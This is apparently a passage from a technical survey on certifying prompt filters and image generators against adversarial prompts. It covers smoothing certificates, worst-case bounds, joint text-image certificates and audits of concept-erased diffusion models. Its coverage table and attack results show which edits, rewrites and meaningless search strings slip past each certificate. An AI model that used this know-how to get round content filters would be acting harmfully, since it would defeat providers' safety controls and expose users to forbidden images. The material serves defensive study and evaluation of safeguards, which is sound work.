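4. Let the vote margin be the share of flagged copies minus the share of unflagged ones. A copy that switches sides lowers the first share and raises the second, so the margin shrinks by at most 2(1 − ρ). The decision is safe if the margin exceeds 2(1 − ρ).

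In a 20-word prompt with 4 words kept, ρ is 0.80 when one word is replaced. The margin must exceed 0.40, so the base filter must flag more than 70% of the copies. When two words are replaced, ρ is 0.63 and the margin must exceed 0.74. When three are replaced, ρ falls below one half and the required margin exceeds 1, which no filter can reach.

Keeping fewer words makes larger guarantees possible in principle, as the table shows for a 20-word prompt.

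| Words kept | Margin needed, 1 replaced | Margin needed, 2 replaced | Margin needed, 3 replaced | Most words any filter can certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.74 | impossible | 2 |
| 8 | 0.80 | impossible | impossible | 1 |

The top row is of little use because the base filter would have to recognise a forbidden request from most of the prompt's words, each seen alone.

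Short prompts are even harder to certify. The prompt "a corpse with a wound covered in blood" has eight words, three of them on the toy filter's list. If the base filter flags any copy that shows at least one listed word, then with three words kept it flags 46 of the 56 possible copies, a margin of 0.64. Certifying one replaced word requires a margin of 0.75, so the certificate fails, as it does for every other choice of k. Yet the filter is robust here. If an attacker replaces "corpse", the base filter still flags 36 of the 56 copies, so the vote still blocks the prompt. The proof can't establish this because it uses only the size of the vote, not the word list.

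One advantage of short prompts is that an operator can run every possible copy instead of a random sample, so the certificate is exact and needs no confidence level. Keeping three of eight words gives 56 copies, and keeping four of 20 gives 4,845.

#### Lowering the threshold

As with Gaussian smoothing, the filter can use a threshold t below one half for the flagged share. A blocked prompt then stays blocked as long as

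p − (1 − ρ) > t,

where p is the flagged share before the attack. With t = 0.1 the corpse prompt gets a certificate for two replaced words.

A low threshold can block harmless prompts. "Blood oranges in a white bowl" has one listed word, "blood", among its six, and half of its three-word copies contain it. A majority vote lets the prompt through because a majority requires more than half, but a filter with a threshold of 0.1 blocks it. The safety-filter certificates discussed below use a threshold about two thousand times lower than 0.1.

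### Deleting words covers insertions too

Masking covers only one-for-one replacement. An attacker who types "cor pse" for "corpse" replaces one word and adds another. This shifts every later word by one position, so the masked copies of the original and altered prompts no longer line up. Deleting words instead of masking them avoids this problem, because the shortened copies don't show where words were removed.

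Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, turn this into a certificate for edit distance, counted in whole words. Each copy loses every word independently with probability q. If an attacker replaces r words, a copy drops all r of them with probability q^r, and the masking argument applies with ρ = q^r. The certified radius is

r = ⌊ log_q (1 − M/2) ⌋,

where M is the vote margin. Huang and colleagues prove that the same radius holds when the attacker mixes insertions, deletions and replacements. Splitting "corpse" in two costs the attacker two edits, so a radius of 2 covers it. An operator can also count in characters by letting each copy lose characters instead of words.

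M is at most 1, which happens when the vote is unanimous, so the deletion rate alone sets the maximum radius. The table compares that maximum with the median radius in the paper's tests, which used the language model RoBERTa as the base classifier.

| Texts | Average words | Deletion rate | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median radius | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 | 3 |
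| Film reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam e-mail | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 | 13 |

On spam and unreliable news, at least half of the texts reach the cap. Long texts contain plenty of redundant evidence, since a classifier given only one word in ten still labels 98% of them correctly.

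The smoothed classifiers were also more accurate under real attacks. TextFooler, a program that swaps words for near-synonyms, cut accuracy on AG-News to 22% for the unprotected classifier and 56% for the smoothed one. Huang and colleagues counted any attack that ran longer than ten minutes as a failure, which makes slow defences look somewhat more robust than they are.

This method is a poor match for image prompts because they are short, typically 6 to 12 tokens. At a deletion rate of 90%, a ten-word prompt keeps one word on average, and 35% of its copies are empty. Huang and colleagues suggest that the method did badly on film reviews because a single word such as "not" can determine the sentiment, whereas the features that identify fake news are spread over the whole text. Image prompts are more like film reviews in this respect, and they are much shorter.

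In the paper's separate formulas for attackers who can only insert or only delete, the certified text is the one the attacker has already edited. An operator who certifies a known forbidden prompt against added words therefore needs the formula for deletions.

### Replacing words with synonyms

Copies full of gaps are hard to classify, so synonym smoothing replaces words with others of similar meaning instead of removing them. The base filter then receives something close to normal text. In the simplest version, each word in a copy is drawn with equal chances from a list that contains the original word and its synonyms. If "corpse", "body" and "cadaver" share one list, swapping "corpse" for "body" in a prompt leaves the mix of copies unchanged, and the attacker gains nothing. The guarantee covers only swaps within a list, so it does not extend to a euphemism, slang term or foreign word that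 nobody listed.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with masking. Its condition for a safe decision is a margin above 2γ(1 − ρ), where γ, between 0 and 1, represents how reliably the filling step restores the meaning. With γ = 1, this is the masking condition derived above. With γ = 0.5, the required margins halve, and a margin of 0.51 becomes enough to certify a 20-word prompt against three replaced words. A value below 1 is valid only if it holds for every text the attacker could submit, so an average measured on ordinary text would not be enough.

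Before relying on the certificate, an operator would also need to check the filling step, which can leak the attacker's word. The proof requires hidden positions to look the same in the original and changed prompts, and the paper defines the filling step as a function of the masked sentence alone. But the method fills the gaps with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and looking up a synonym requires the hidden word. If the attacker has changed "corpse" to "doll", the copy may show "dummy" where it would have shown "cadaver". The copies match only when the old and new words have the same synonym list, which again restricts the certificate to listed synonyms.

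Before any masking, a language model shortens the prompt to its most informative words, and the certified radius is measured in changes to the shortened version. Changing one word in the typed prompt could alter which words the model keeps, and so count as several changes.

After filling, CluCERT groups the copies by meaning and takes the vote only within the largest group. The radius grows if this raises the winning label's share of the vote and lowers the other labels' shares. However, an attacked prompt produces its own copies, and its largest group may be different. The counting argument for masking does not cover a vote within a group.

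### The worst filter that fits the votes

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works for any kind of noise. It gives the best possible bound when all the operator knows about the base filter is p, the share of the original prompt's copies that the filter flags.

The method looks for the worst-case base filter, which flags as few of the attacked prompt's copies as possible while still flagging a share p of the original prompt's copies, as the operator observed. This filter therefore first flags copies that are common among those of the original prompt and rare among those of the attacked one.

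This is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items by weight and value. Each possible copy is an item. Its weight is the probability that the noise produces it from the original prompt, and its value is the probability that the noise produces it from the attacked one. The solution is to sort the copies by the ratio of value to weight and add them, lowest ratio first, until their weights sum to p. Their total value is then the smallest flagged share that the attacked prompt can have.

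For example, suppose the noise replaces each token 25% of the time with a different random token from a vocabulary of 50,257, and the attacker changes one token. Only the changed position matters.

| What the copy shows there | Chance from the original prompt | Chance from the attacked prompt |
|---|---|---|
| the original token | 75% | 0.0005% |
| some third token | 25% | 25% |
| the attacker's token | 0.0005% | 75% |

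Suppose the base filter flags 95% of the original prompt's copies. The worst filter flags everything in the first row, which covers 75 of those percentage points and adds almost nothing to the attacked prompt's flagged share. The other 20 points come from the second row, where they add 20 points to that share. The attacked prompt is therefore guaranteed a flagged share of about 20%. With two changed tokens the guarantee drops to about 1.25%, and with three it is practically zero.

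For masking, where each token disappears independently with probability β, the calculation reduces to

p′ ≥ p − (1 − β^d)

for d changed tokens. This is the earlier masking bound with ρ = β^d. Chen and colleagues prove that random replacement never gives a smaller radius than masking at the same flagged share, unless β is very close to 1. With a realistic vocabulary the advantage almost disappears: in their comparison of twelve settings, the two radii differ in only one.

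#### Radii of one or two tokens

Chen and colleagues computed certificates for 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. Their base filters are language models instructed to label a request safe or unsafe, and another model repairs each corrupted copy before the filter classifies it. With random replacement and a million copies per request, the average certified radius was 1.02 changed tokens for Vicuna-7B, 1.54 for Llama-3-8B and 2.02 for GPT-4o. Computing all the certificates took about two weeks on eight data-centre graphics processors.

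The filters in these tests block a request when the flagged share exceeds 0.0046%. The radii depend on this threshold, as the paper's recalculation for three of the models shows.

| Threshold | Average radius (random replacement) |
|---|---|
| 0.0046% | 1.63 |
| 0.1% | 1.11 |
| 1% | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0 |
| 50% | 0 |

Chen and colleagues set the threshold using a test on harmless chatbot prompts. If the base filter flags none of a prompt's 100,000 copies, the true share of copies it would flag is below 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ with 99% confidence, and they use that value as the threshold. They point out that they chose the threshold using these same prompts, so the test does not establish a false alarm rate for harmless prompts in general.

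### A joint certificate for text and images

A filter that reads a text together with an image faces attackers who can change both. Delattre and colleagues certify such a filter with what they call hybrid smoothing. Their base filter is LLaVA-Guard, a model that uses a written safety policy to label a text-image pair safe or unsafe.

The certified filter classifies text-image pairs, such as a meme and its caption. It needs a picture as input, so it cannot check a text-to-image prompt before the image is generated. The closest use in image generation would be an editing service, where the user uploads a picture with an instruction.

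Separate certificates for the text and the image do not guarantee robustness when both change, because each assumes that the other stays fixed. An attacker can make a small change to the image that removes most of the margin, then change a word to flip the decision, while staying within both limits.

Hybrid smoothing randomly replaces tokens in the text and adds Gaussian noise to the image. The likelihood ratio of a corrupted copy is the product of its text and image ratios, and the worst-case filter flags the copies whose ratio is below some cut-off. With text alone, many copies have the same ratio, so the knapsack has to split a group of them. Gaussian noise breaks these ties, so exactly one cut-off matches the observed share p, and it can be found by bisection.

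The result is easiest to read when the text noise is masking. If the attacker changes d tokens and moves the image by a distance r, the guaranteed flagged share is

β^d · Φ( Φ⁻¹( (p − 1 + β^d) / β^d ) − r/σ ),

provided that p exceeds 1 − β^d. With d = 0 this is the Gaussian formula for embeddings, and with r = 0 it is the masking bound. The table works out the largest r for p = 0.95, β = 0.25 and σ = 1.

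| Changed tokens | Image radius, threshold 0.0046% | Image radius, threshold 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 4.4 | none |
| 2 | 2.3 | none |
| 3 | none | none |

Anyone implementing the method should follow the paper's main theorem, not its last appendix. In the theorem, the guaranteed share falls as r grows and has to stay above the threshold. The appendix reverses both statements.

#### The meme experiments

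The main test uses Hateful Memes, a public collection of captioned pictures. Delattre and colleagues removed captions that LLaVA-Guard flagged without the picture, erased the text printed on the images, and kept 400 pairs in which the caption and picture are each safe alone but unsafe together. They then compared methods on 100 of these pairs for which text-only or joint smoothing could give at least some guarantee.

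| Average certified budget | One half of the input attacked | Joint certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between images | 3.99 | 3.76, with one added token |
| Tokens added at the end | 3.26 | 3.07 |
| Tokens changed anywhere | 1.02 | 0.33 |

Compared with the separate certificates, the joint certificate loses little for added tokens but two thirds for changed ones. If no pair is certified against more than one changed token, an average of 0.33 means that at least two thirds of the pairs have no joint guarantee against any changed token. Delattre and colleagues conclude in conference slides that the joint certificate loses little, which is wrong for changed tokens.

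The selection of pairs also raises the averages. If the other 300 pairs all had a budget of zero, the average over all 400 would be about 0.8 added tokens instead of 3.07. On a broader benchmark of 1,680 pairs, just 7.5% were unsafe only in combination, and those had an average budget of 3.62 added tokens. Against added tokens alone, erase-and-check covers 20 with 21 runs of the filter.

At a higher corruption rate, the method certifies fewer pairs but with larger budgets. At β = 0.1 it certified 82% of the pairs, with an average budget of 2.3 tokens, and at β = 0.5 it certified 59%, with an average of 4. The percentages in this comparison are all multiples of one seventeenth, so it may rest on as few as 17 pairs.

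Delattre and colleagues also tried an older approach that gives the filter only a random part of the words and image patches. It certified none of 100 pairs. They attribute this to the flagged share falling below the threshold of 0.0046%, but the average share was 12% with half of the input kept. The result is better explained by the masking argument. With half of the words kept, one changed word appears in half of the copies, so the flagged share would have to exceed 50% to certify a pair.

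Certification took about 500 seconds per pair with 10,000 copies on an Nvidia H100 processor. A faster variant took 44 seconds but gave smaller budgets.

#### Where the added text begins

The certificate for added tokens corrupts only the part of the text where an attacker would add them, which keeps accuracy high because the original request stays readable. But the operator of a live filter receives one string and cannot tell which words the attacker added. Chen and colleagues make this point about their own tests and corrupt everything after the first ten tokens. The better figures from Delattre and colleagues therefore apply only where something outside the prompt marks the boundary, such as a template whose opening the operator wrote.

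Without a known boundary, the noise has to cover the whole text, which lowers accuracy, as the figures in the paper's appendix show. The base filter starts at 100%, presumably because the test contains only pairs that it already classified correctly.

| Share of tokens corrupted | Accuracy, noise on added part only | Accuracy, noise on whole text |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 76% |
| 25% | 95% | 32% |
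| 50% | 89% | 4% |

These figures are for noise on the text alone. Strong image noise lowers the first column by another 4 to 8 points.

### What a threshold of 0.0046% means in use

Delattre and colleagues adopt the threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ from Chen and colleagues. If four copies out of 10,000 are flagged, the true share of flagged copies is above this threshold with 99% confidence. Delattre and colleagues call the threshold conservative because an attacker must raise the share of "safe" votes above 99.995% to get through. In a test with 20 pairs, an attack within the certified budget raised that share to about 74%, if the paper's figures are shares of votes, so the certificate held where a majority vote would have let the input through.

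The certificate concerns the true share of copies that are flagged, which a live filter can only estimate. If an attacked prompt's true share is just above the threshold, a run of 10,000 copies contains no flagged copy 63% of the time. The filter needs about 100,000 copies for a 99% chance of at least one flagged copy, which takes more than seven minutes per request at the fastest speed in the paper.

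The filter can also block harmless prompts, because it has to block any input for which the base filter flags more than one in 21,700 noisy copies. Random replacement makes this threshold easy to exceed. With a corruption rate of 25% and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the word "gore" appears in about one in 20,000 noisy copies of a ten-token prompt. If the base filter flags every copy that contains "gore", that word alone is enough to make the filter block every ten-token prompt.

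The filters of Chen and colleagues avoid this on harmless chatbot prompts because they are instructed to treat anything unclear as safe and the repair step removes many stray words. An image filter has less room for leniency, because "A red fox in the gore" is a clear request, and a provider that forbids visible blood wants it flagged. Delattre and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate on harmless inputs, so it is unknown how often their filter would block an ordinary pair.

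### When one or two words decide

Delattre and colleagues attribute the small budgets for changed tokens to the inputs, because changing one or two tokens is often enough to turn an unsafe image-text pair into a safe one. In their example, a picture is captioned "Look how many people love you", and replacing "love" with "hate" can flip the decision.

Chen and colleagues derive a limit on the certified radius from this. Let K be the smallest number of tokens whose removal leaves nothing unsafe in the request. An attacker who replaces those K tokens gets a harmless text, which a correct filter should allow. So a filter that judges every nearby text correctly cannot have a certified radius above K − 1. They marked the decisive tokens by hand in the 50 AdvBench requests and found an average limit of 2.12. The radius of 2.02 for GPT-4o is close to that limit.

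With a radius above the limit, the filter is guaranteed to flag some texts that are no longer harmful. When GPT-4o repaired the masked copies, the average radius rose to 2.76. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to GPT-4o's tendency to infer a harmful request from the context even after the decisive words are removed.

For image prompts, the largest possible certified radius is often zero. "A red fox in the gore" has one decisive word, and a filter certified to block it after any one-word replacement would also have to block "a red fox in the snow". The corpse prompt has three decisive words, so its radius could be at most 2.

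The limit allows for better proofs wherever the computed radius is far below K − 1. Chen and colleagues tested this by repeating each request five times. This raised the limit to 14.6, but the radius for Llama-3-8B reached only 6.6. Most of the gap arises because the noise alters decisive and irrelevant words equally often, and the rest because the bound assumes a worst-case filter.

The knapsack bound is already the best one that follows from a single vote share, so a better solver for the same problem cannot tighten it. A tighter bound requires more information about the base filter. Chen and colleagues propose using the filter's vote shares on several related texts at once, which would rule out many of the contrived filters that the current bound allows for. Both teams also suggest using a limit on how fast the base filter's output can change. In the corpse example, knowing the word list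 was enough to prove a radius of 1, where the masking bound gave no guarantee.

Knowing more about the filter can raise a certified radius only to K − 1. A certificate restricted to synonyms can go further because it excludes replacements that make the picture harmless. For the prompt "a nude figure on a beach", it can cover the change from "nude" to "naked" without requiring the filter to block "a clay figure on a beach".

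## Statistical bounds on the whole image generator

The prompt filter certificates described so far apply to the filter's label. When the label is "block", the system generates no image. Forbidden images can therefore reach users only through prompts labeled "allow", and for those prompts the certificates don't limit what the image shows.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test of two layers of a commercial system. OpenAI generated images from 3,112 prompts designed to break its content policy, and a grading model judged 685 of the images to be violations. The prompt filter alone would have stopped 529 of these. The filter and a second model that checks images would together have stopped 658, leaving 27.

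The same counts give three different failure rates. The prompt filter missed 22.8% of the violations, the two layers together missed 3.9%, and 0.9% of all the prompts would have ended with a violating image on the user's screen. The combined miss rate can't be calculated from each layer's rate alone. The image check missed 12.7% of the violations, so if the two layers' misses were independent, about 20 images would have passed both. In fact 27 did, presumably because some requests are hard for both layers.

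OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports a newer test in which 1.09% and 1.41% of adversarial prompts led to a violating image for two new models, compared with 1.64% for the older one. These rates were measured on a fixed set of prompts and are not bounds.

### What an end-to-end bound would state

With the notation used earlier for the filter f, the generator G, the noise s and the provider's rule J, an end-to-end bound has the form

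Pr( f(p) = "allow" and J(G(p, s)) = 1 ) ≤ B,

where the prompt p is a random draw from a stated distribution. The auditor estimates the probability from a sample, so the bound also comes with a confidence level.

The distribution of prompts matters as much as B. In the *InGuard* evaluation, prompts labelled risky produced a risky picture between 22% and 94% of the time, depending on the category and the generator, while prompts in harmless categories did so at most 3.2% of the time. An operator could therefore get a very small B by sampling mostly harmless prompts.

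No published work appears to give a statistical bound for a prompt filter and an image generator together. The closest is *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Mansi, Marzari and Leofante, September 2026), which does not cover filters. It audits generators that developers have edited to remove a concept, such as violence, a painter's style or a celebrity's face.

Such edits are approximate, and the concept may survive them. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes edits that make a concept less likely from edits that interfere with how the model guides the picture. After the second kind of edit, an unusual prompt might still produce the concept.

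### Steering, checking and generating

For each concept, Mansi and colleagues train three linear classifiers (logistic regressions), each on its own 800 prompts about the concept and 800 neutral ones. They keep another 600 prompts about the concept for the audit.

1. The first classifier, called the probe, separates concept prompts from neutral ones by their embeddings. Its weight vector, scaled to length 1, gives a direction d along which the concept gets stronger or weaker.
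2. The audit takes the embedding x of each of the 600 prompts and moves it along d by many random amounts s, to x − s(x·d)d. The paper calls this steering.
3. The second classifier checks whether the steered embedding still carries the concept.
4. The edited generator makes images from the embeddings that pass this check.
5. The third classifier reads each image's CLIP embedding and decides whether the concept is visible.

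The paper describes steering as an adversarial search for the worst case, but the audit draws the steering distances at random from a neighbourhood of the point where the second classifier changes its answer. Many of the tested embeddings therefore probably carry the concept only weakly. The appendix's list of settings omits the size of this neighbourhood.

### The theorem and its example

Let a be the share of steered embeddings that fail the embedding check, and b the share of generated images that show the concept. Let e₁ and e₂ be the measured error rates of the embedding classifier and the image classifier, and m the sum of four sampling margins.

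**Theorem.** With confidence at least 1 − δ, the probability that the generator produces the concept is at most a + b + e₁ + e₂ + m.

1. A steered embedding either has lost the concept or still carries it. The proof counts every embedding that has lost it as a leak, which is cautious. The leak probability is then at most the true share of lost embeddings plus the true share of images that show the concept among the rest.
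2. The classifiers only approximate these true shares. Each observed share is off by at most the classifier's error rate, so the proof adds e₁ and e₂.
3. All four quantities are estimates from finite samples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true mean of n independent measurements between 0 and 1 exceeds the sample mean by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nε²). A margin of ε with failure probability δ′ therefore takes n = ln(1/δ′)/(2ε²) measurements.
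4. The chance that any of the four margins fails is at most the sum of the four failure probabilities, which is δ.

Mansi and colleagues use a margin of 0.005 and a failure probability of 0.001 for each of the two text quantities, and a margin of 0.015 and a failure probability of 0.004 for each of the two image quantities. The failure probabilities add up to 0.01, which gives 99% confidence. With these values, the formula in step 3 requires 138,156 steered embeddings and 12,270 images.

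Their worked example is SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, before any editing, with violence as the concept.

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Embeddings that failed the check (a) | 0.268 |
| Images that showed violence (b) | 0.158 |
| Error rate of the embedding classifier (e₁) | 0.134 |
| Error rate of the image classifier (e₂) | 0.137 |
| Four sampling margins (m) | 0.040 |
| Upper bound | 0.737 |

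The first two terms sum to 0.426, which is the measured part, and the other three sum to 0.311, which is the allowance. The total means that, with 99% confidence, the chance of a violent image is at most 73.7%.

Only 0.158 of this total comes from counting violent images. More than half of the total comes from the text stage, where the audit observes no images.

The proof also has a small gap. It splits the cases by whether an embedding truly carries the concept, but the audit generates images from the embeddings that the classifier accepts, which is a slightly different group. Splitting by whether the classifier accepts an embedding closes the gap. It also tightens the bound, because the audit observes the share of rejected embeddings directly and the bound no longer includes e₁ or its margin. In the example, the bound falls from 0.737 to 0.598. An auditor could also skip the embedding check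 and generate images from a sample of all the steered embeddings. If violence appeared in 15.8% of those images too, the bound would be about 0.33.

### How many independent samples there are

Each main experiment uses 138,156 embeddings made from 600 prompts, with about 230 steered versions of each prompt. The worked example uses the same number of embeddings, made from 714 prompts. Mansi and colleagues argue that reusing prompts is legitimate because Hoeffding's inequality requires independent trials, not distinct prompts, and each trial uses a fresh random steering distance.

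The argument holds if the prompts are treated as fixed. The only randomness then comes from the steering distances and the generator's noise, and the margin of 0.005 is correct for the average over the neighbourhoods of those particular prompts.

It fails if the bound is meant to cover prompts about the concept in general, and the paper's lemma for the text stage describes the sample that way. Two steered versions of one prompt tend to behave alike, so only the prompts count as independent samples. With 600 prompts, the margin of 0.005 grows to √(ln 1000 / 1200), or about 0.076. In the worked example, with 714 prompts, the four margins together grow from 0.040 to about 0.26, and the bound rises from 0.737 to about 0.96. The corrected version of the proof would give about 0.76.

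Hoeffding's inequality assumes the worst case, so the real uncertainty may be smaller. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the variance of an average score into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to random variation in the answers. Repeating the same question reduces only the second part. If the leak rates of different prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then with 600 prompts and 230 versions of each, the standard error of the average is about 0.012, roughly nine times that of 138,000 independent trials. More versions of the same prompts would barely reduce this error.

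The prompts are also a narrow sample. For each celebrity, the language model Claude paraphrased a single template, "An image of" followed by the name. For violent, sexual and hateful content, the team kept only prompts that a text classifier scored as clearly harmful. The sample therefore probably underrepresents euphemisms and indirect descriptions, which are the hard cases for a prompt filter.

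### Why attack tests give a moving number

Mansi and colleagues begin their case for certification with an experiment on SD-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion. They applied three methods of suppressing sexual content to the model, then attacked each resulting version with MMA-Diffusion, P4D and Ring-A-Bell under different query limits, repeating each test with five random seeds.

| Suppression method | Success with 100 queries | Success with 10,000 queries | Highest of the five runs at 10,000 |
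|---|---|---|---|
| ESD (retrains some weights) | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| UCE (computes new weights directly) | 0% | 65% | 80% |
| TraSCE (steers generation, no retraining) | 0% | 60% | 80% |

A developer who stopped at 100 queries would have reported three perfect results. The curves were still rising at 10,000 queries, so the higher figures are not final either.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer an explanation based on language models. Each query has its own probability of producing the unwanted output, and most of the risk often lies in the few queries with the highest probabilities. Larger samples tend to include queries with higher probabilities. They found that the highest probability grows with sample size regularly enough to forecast. In 86% of cases involving misuse, forecasts made from 900 queries were within a factor of ten of the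 highest probability among 90,000. These forecasts are not bounds, and they assume an attacker who doesn't adapt. An attacker who learns from each failure should find high-probability queries sooner.

The bound of Mansi and colleagues covers random draws near the concept, not an attacker who searches, so it does not depend on how long anyone searches. Their certified bound for UCE on SD-Turbo is 0.492, averaged over hateful, sexual and violent content, while the attacks on sexual content reached 65%. The paper does not give a separate bound for sexual content, and the two figures conflict only if that bound is below 0.65.

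### The comparison on 36 cases

The main experiment covers two generators, six editing methods and three categories of concept: ten artistic styles, three kinds of unsafe content and ten celebrities. In 32 of the 36 combinations, the average certified bound is higher than the average success rate of every attack tried. In the other four, at least one attack has a higher average success rate than the average bound.

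| Generator | Editing method | Category | Best attack | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | MACE | artistic styles | 50.2% (P4D) | 42.7% |
| SD-Turbo | MACE | unsafe content | 25.0% (Ring-A-Bell) | 21.9% |
| SDXL-Turbo | MACE | unsafe content | 36.9% (MMA-Diffusion) | 32.5% |
| SDXL-Turbo | CoGFD | artistic styles | 15.3% (MMA-Diffusion) | 15.1% |

These attacks don't disprove the theorem, because its bound covers different inputs. The bound applies to an average over embeddings that lie along one learned direction from ordinary prompts, in a space that has 2,048 dimensions in SDXL-Turbo. The attack programs could move in any direction that some string of tokens could reach, and they searched for the inputs most likely to succeed.

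Mansi and colleagues found that the successful prompts were strings with hardly any meaning, which they call unrealistic. Calling them unrealistic is a weak defence, since an attacker can paste such strings in. The researchers suggest training the probe on attack prompts, which might catch more strings of the same kind, but the probe would still rely on a single direction.

The other 32 cases are weaker evidence than Mansi and colleagues suggest. They treat the gap between the bound and the attack rate as leakage that the attacks missed. The largest gap is for celebrities on SD-Turbo after an edit called SSD, where the bound is 65.2% and the best attack reached 13.3%. But any loose upper bound exceeds the attack rates, as a bound of 100% always would. The gap could consist of real leakage, classifier error or rejected embeddings, and the results do not separate these.

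Proving hidden leakage would require a lower bound. For language models, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes one for a fixed prompt by searching for harmful answers and adding up their exact probabilities.

Six of the 36 certified bounds are also surprisingly low, at under 0.16. Each bound includes both classifiers' error rates and margins totaling 0.04. The average accuracies in the paper's appendix imply error rates that add up to about 0.12 or 0.13, so a typical bound should be at least 0.16 even if no image showed the concept. The lowest bound, 0.051 for UCE on artistic styles, leaves only 0.011 for both error rates and all measured failures. Either the classifiers were far more accurate on the concepts in these six cases than on average, or the published bounds leave out some of the error rates or margins.

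### Average-case and worst-case bounds

The paper's introduction states that the bound holds "uniformly over the concept neighbourhood". The theorem proves something weaker. Write q(x) for the probability that embedding x produces the forbidden concept, over the generator's random noise. The two claims are

- average case: the mean of q(x) over the chosen distribution is at most B;
- worst case: q(x) is at most B for every x in the neighbourhood.

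If the average is 0.05, 5% of the embeddings could still produce the forbidden picture every time, and an attacker who finds one can reuse it. Markov's inequality limits how common such embeddings are. If the average is at most B, then at most a fraction B/τ of embeddings have a probability q(x) of τ or more of producing the picture. With B = 0.05, at most 10% of embeddings can produce it at least half the time.

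The same limit applies to statistical bounds on filters. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) choose the instructions for a language-model filter so that its rate of missed attacks stays below a set level with 90% confidence. They state that the guarantee does not extend to attackers who adapt or try repeatedly. In their tests, one set of instructions without a certificate let through 80% of attacks within 40 tries. Instructions certified at 10% let through at most 7% within 100 tries, although the certificate does not cover repeated tries.

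*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a bound that holds for every prompt, however it was chosen. The method combines k models and returns an output only if enough of them would have produced it with similar probability. Its risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, where the operator chooses R and s. The method sometimes refuses to answer, and it doesn't protect against a prompt that makes all the models produce unsafe output. It also needs the exact probability of each output. Models that build an image token by token can compute this, but diffusion models cannot readily do so.

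### Auditing a filter and a generator together

The audit by Mansi and colleagues would have to start from typed prompts to also cover a prompt filter. Steered embeddings have no text for a text-based filter to check, and because of the embedding gap they may not match any prompt. A filter that works on embeddings could check them, but the result would then apply to users who submit embeddings rather than typed prompts.

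The audit would also have to count how often the filter allows a prompt and the generator then produces a forbidden image. Separate bounds for the filter and the generator are a poor substitute because both can fail on the same prompt, as OpenAI's two layers did. Also generating images from the blocked prompts, as OpenAI did, shows how much each layer contributes.

If the auditor generates one image per prompt and the prompts are independent, the trials are independent too. The auditor can then replace Hoeffding's inequality with the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound, which both Jawad and colleagues and Nazeri and colleagues use. The difference is large when failures are rare. With no failures among 600 prompts, the upper limit at 99% confidence is 6.2% by Hoeffding and 0.8% by the exact method. For OpenAI's 27 failures among 3,112 prompts, the limits are 3.6% and about 1.3%. The 1.3%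 figure would be an end-to-end bound if the prompts were a random sample from a stated distribution and the grader made no mistakes. But OpenAI designed the prompts to be difficult, so they are not a random sample from any distribution a provider could easily describe.

The upper bound needs an allowance for forbidden images that the image judge misses, since these are the only judging errors that can make it too low. People could check a random sample of the trials that the judge counted as safe. If they found no forbidden images among 2,000, the allowance at 99% confidence would be about 0.2 percentage points. The judge also has to be a different model from the filter. *C-SafeGen* (2026), which bounds the risk of a complete language-model setup with its safety measures, defines risk as the guardrail model's own score, so it doesn't count harm that the guardrail misses.

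Any such bound holds only for the system that was tested. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) certifies the error rate of safety judges for language models, but only while the generator's weights, sampling settings and system prompt, and the distribution of user prompts, stay the same. An image service would have to repeat the audit if it adopted a new generator or a new prompt-rewriting step.

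## Writing a guarantee for a prompt filter and checking it

An operator who wants a guarantee first has to decide which attackers it should cover, because no certificate covers all six attack types. In the table, "within a budget" means the proof holds up to a stated number of edits or a stated distance. The last column lists what researchers tested each row's certificates on.

| Attack type | Embedding radius | Erase-and-check | Masking vote | Deletion vote | Checking every edit | Tested on |
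|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Character edits | not covered | not covered | within a budget, if no word splits or merges | within a budget | within a budget (one edit) | news, film reviews, e-mail |
| 2. Added words | not covered | covered for one block; within a budget if scattered | within a budget, at the end only | within a budget | within a budget (one token) | language-model prompts, captioned memes, news, film reviews, e-mail |
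| 3. Substituted words | not covered | not covered | within a budget | within a budget | within a budget (one token) | language-model prompts, captioned memes, news, film reviews, e-mail |
| 4. Full rewrites | not covered | not covered | not covered | not covered | not covered | nothing |
| 5. Meaningless strings found by search | not covered | not covered | not covered | not covered | not covered | nothing |
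| 6. Embeddings supplied directly | within a budget | not covered | not covered | not covered | not covered | generated images, vectors of toxic text |

Erase-and-check covers an added block of any length only because the generator truncates long prompts. If a search program only adds its string to an intact forbidden request, the second row applies instead of the fifth. An embedding radius covers any typed prompt whose vector falls inside it, but nobody can yet convert the radius into a useful number of edits. Statistical bounds on the whole generator have no column because they cover random draws from a stated distribution, not an attacker's search.

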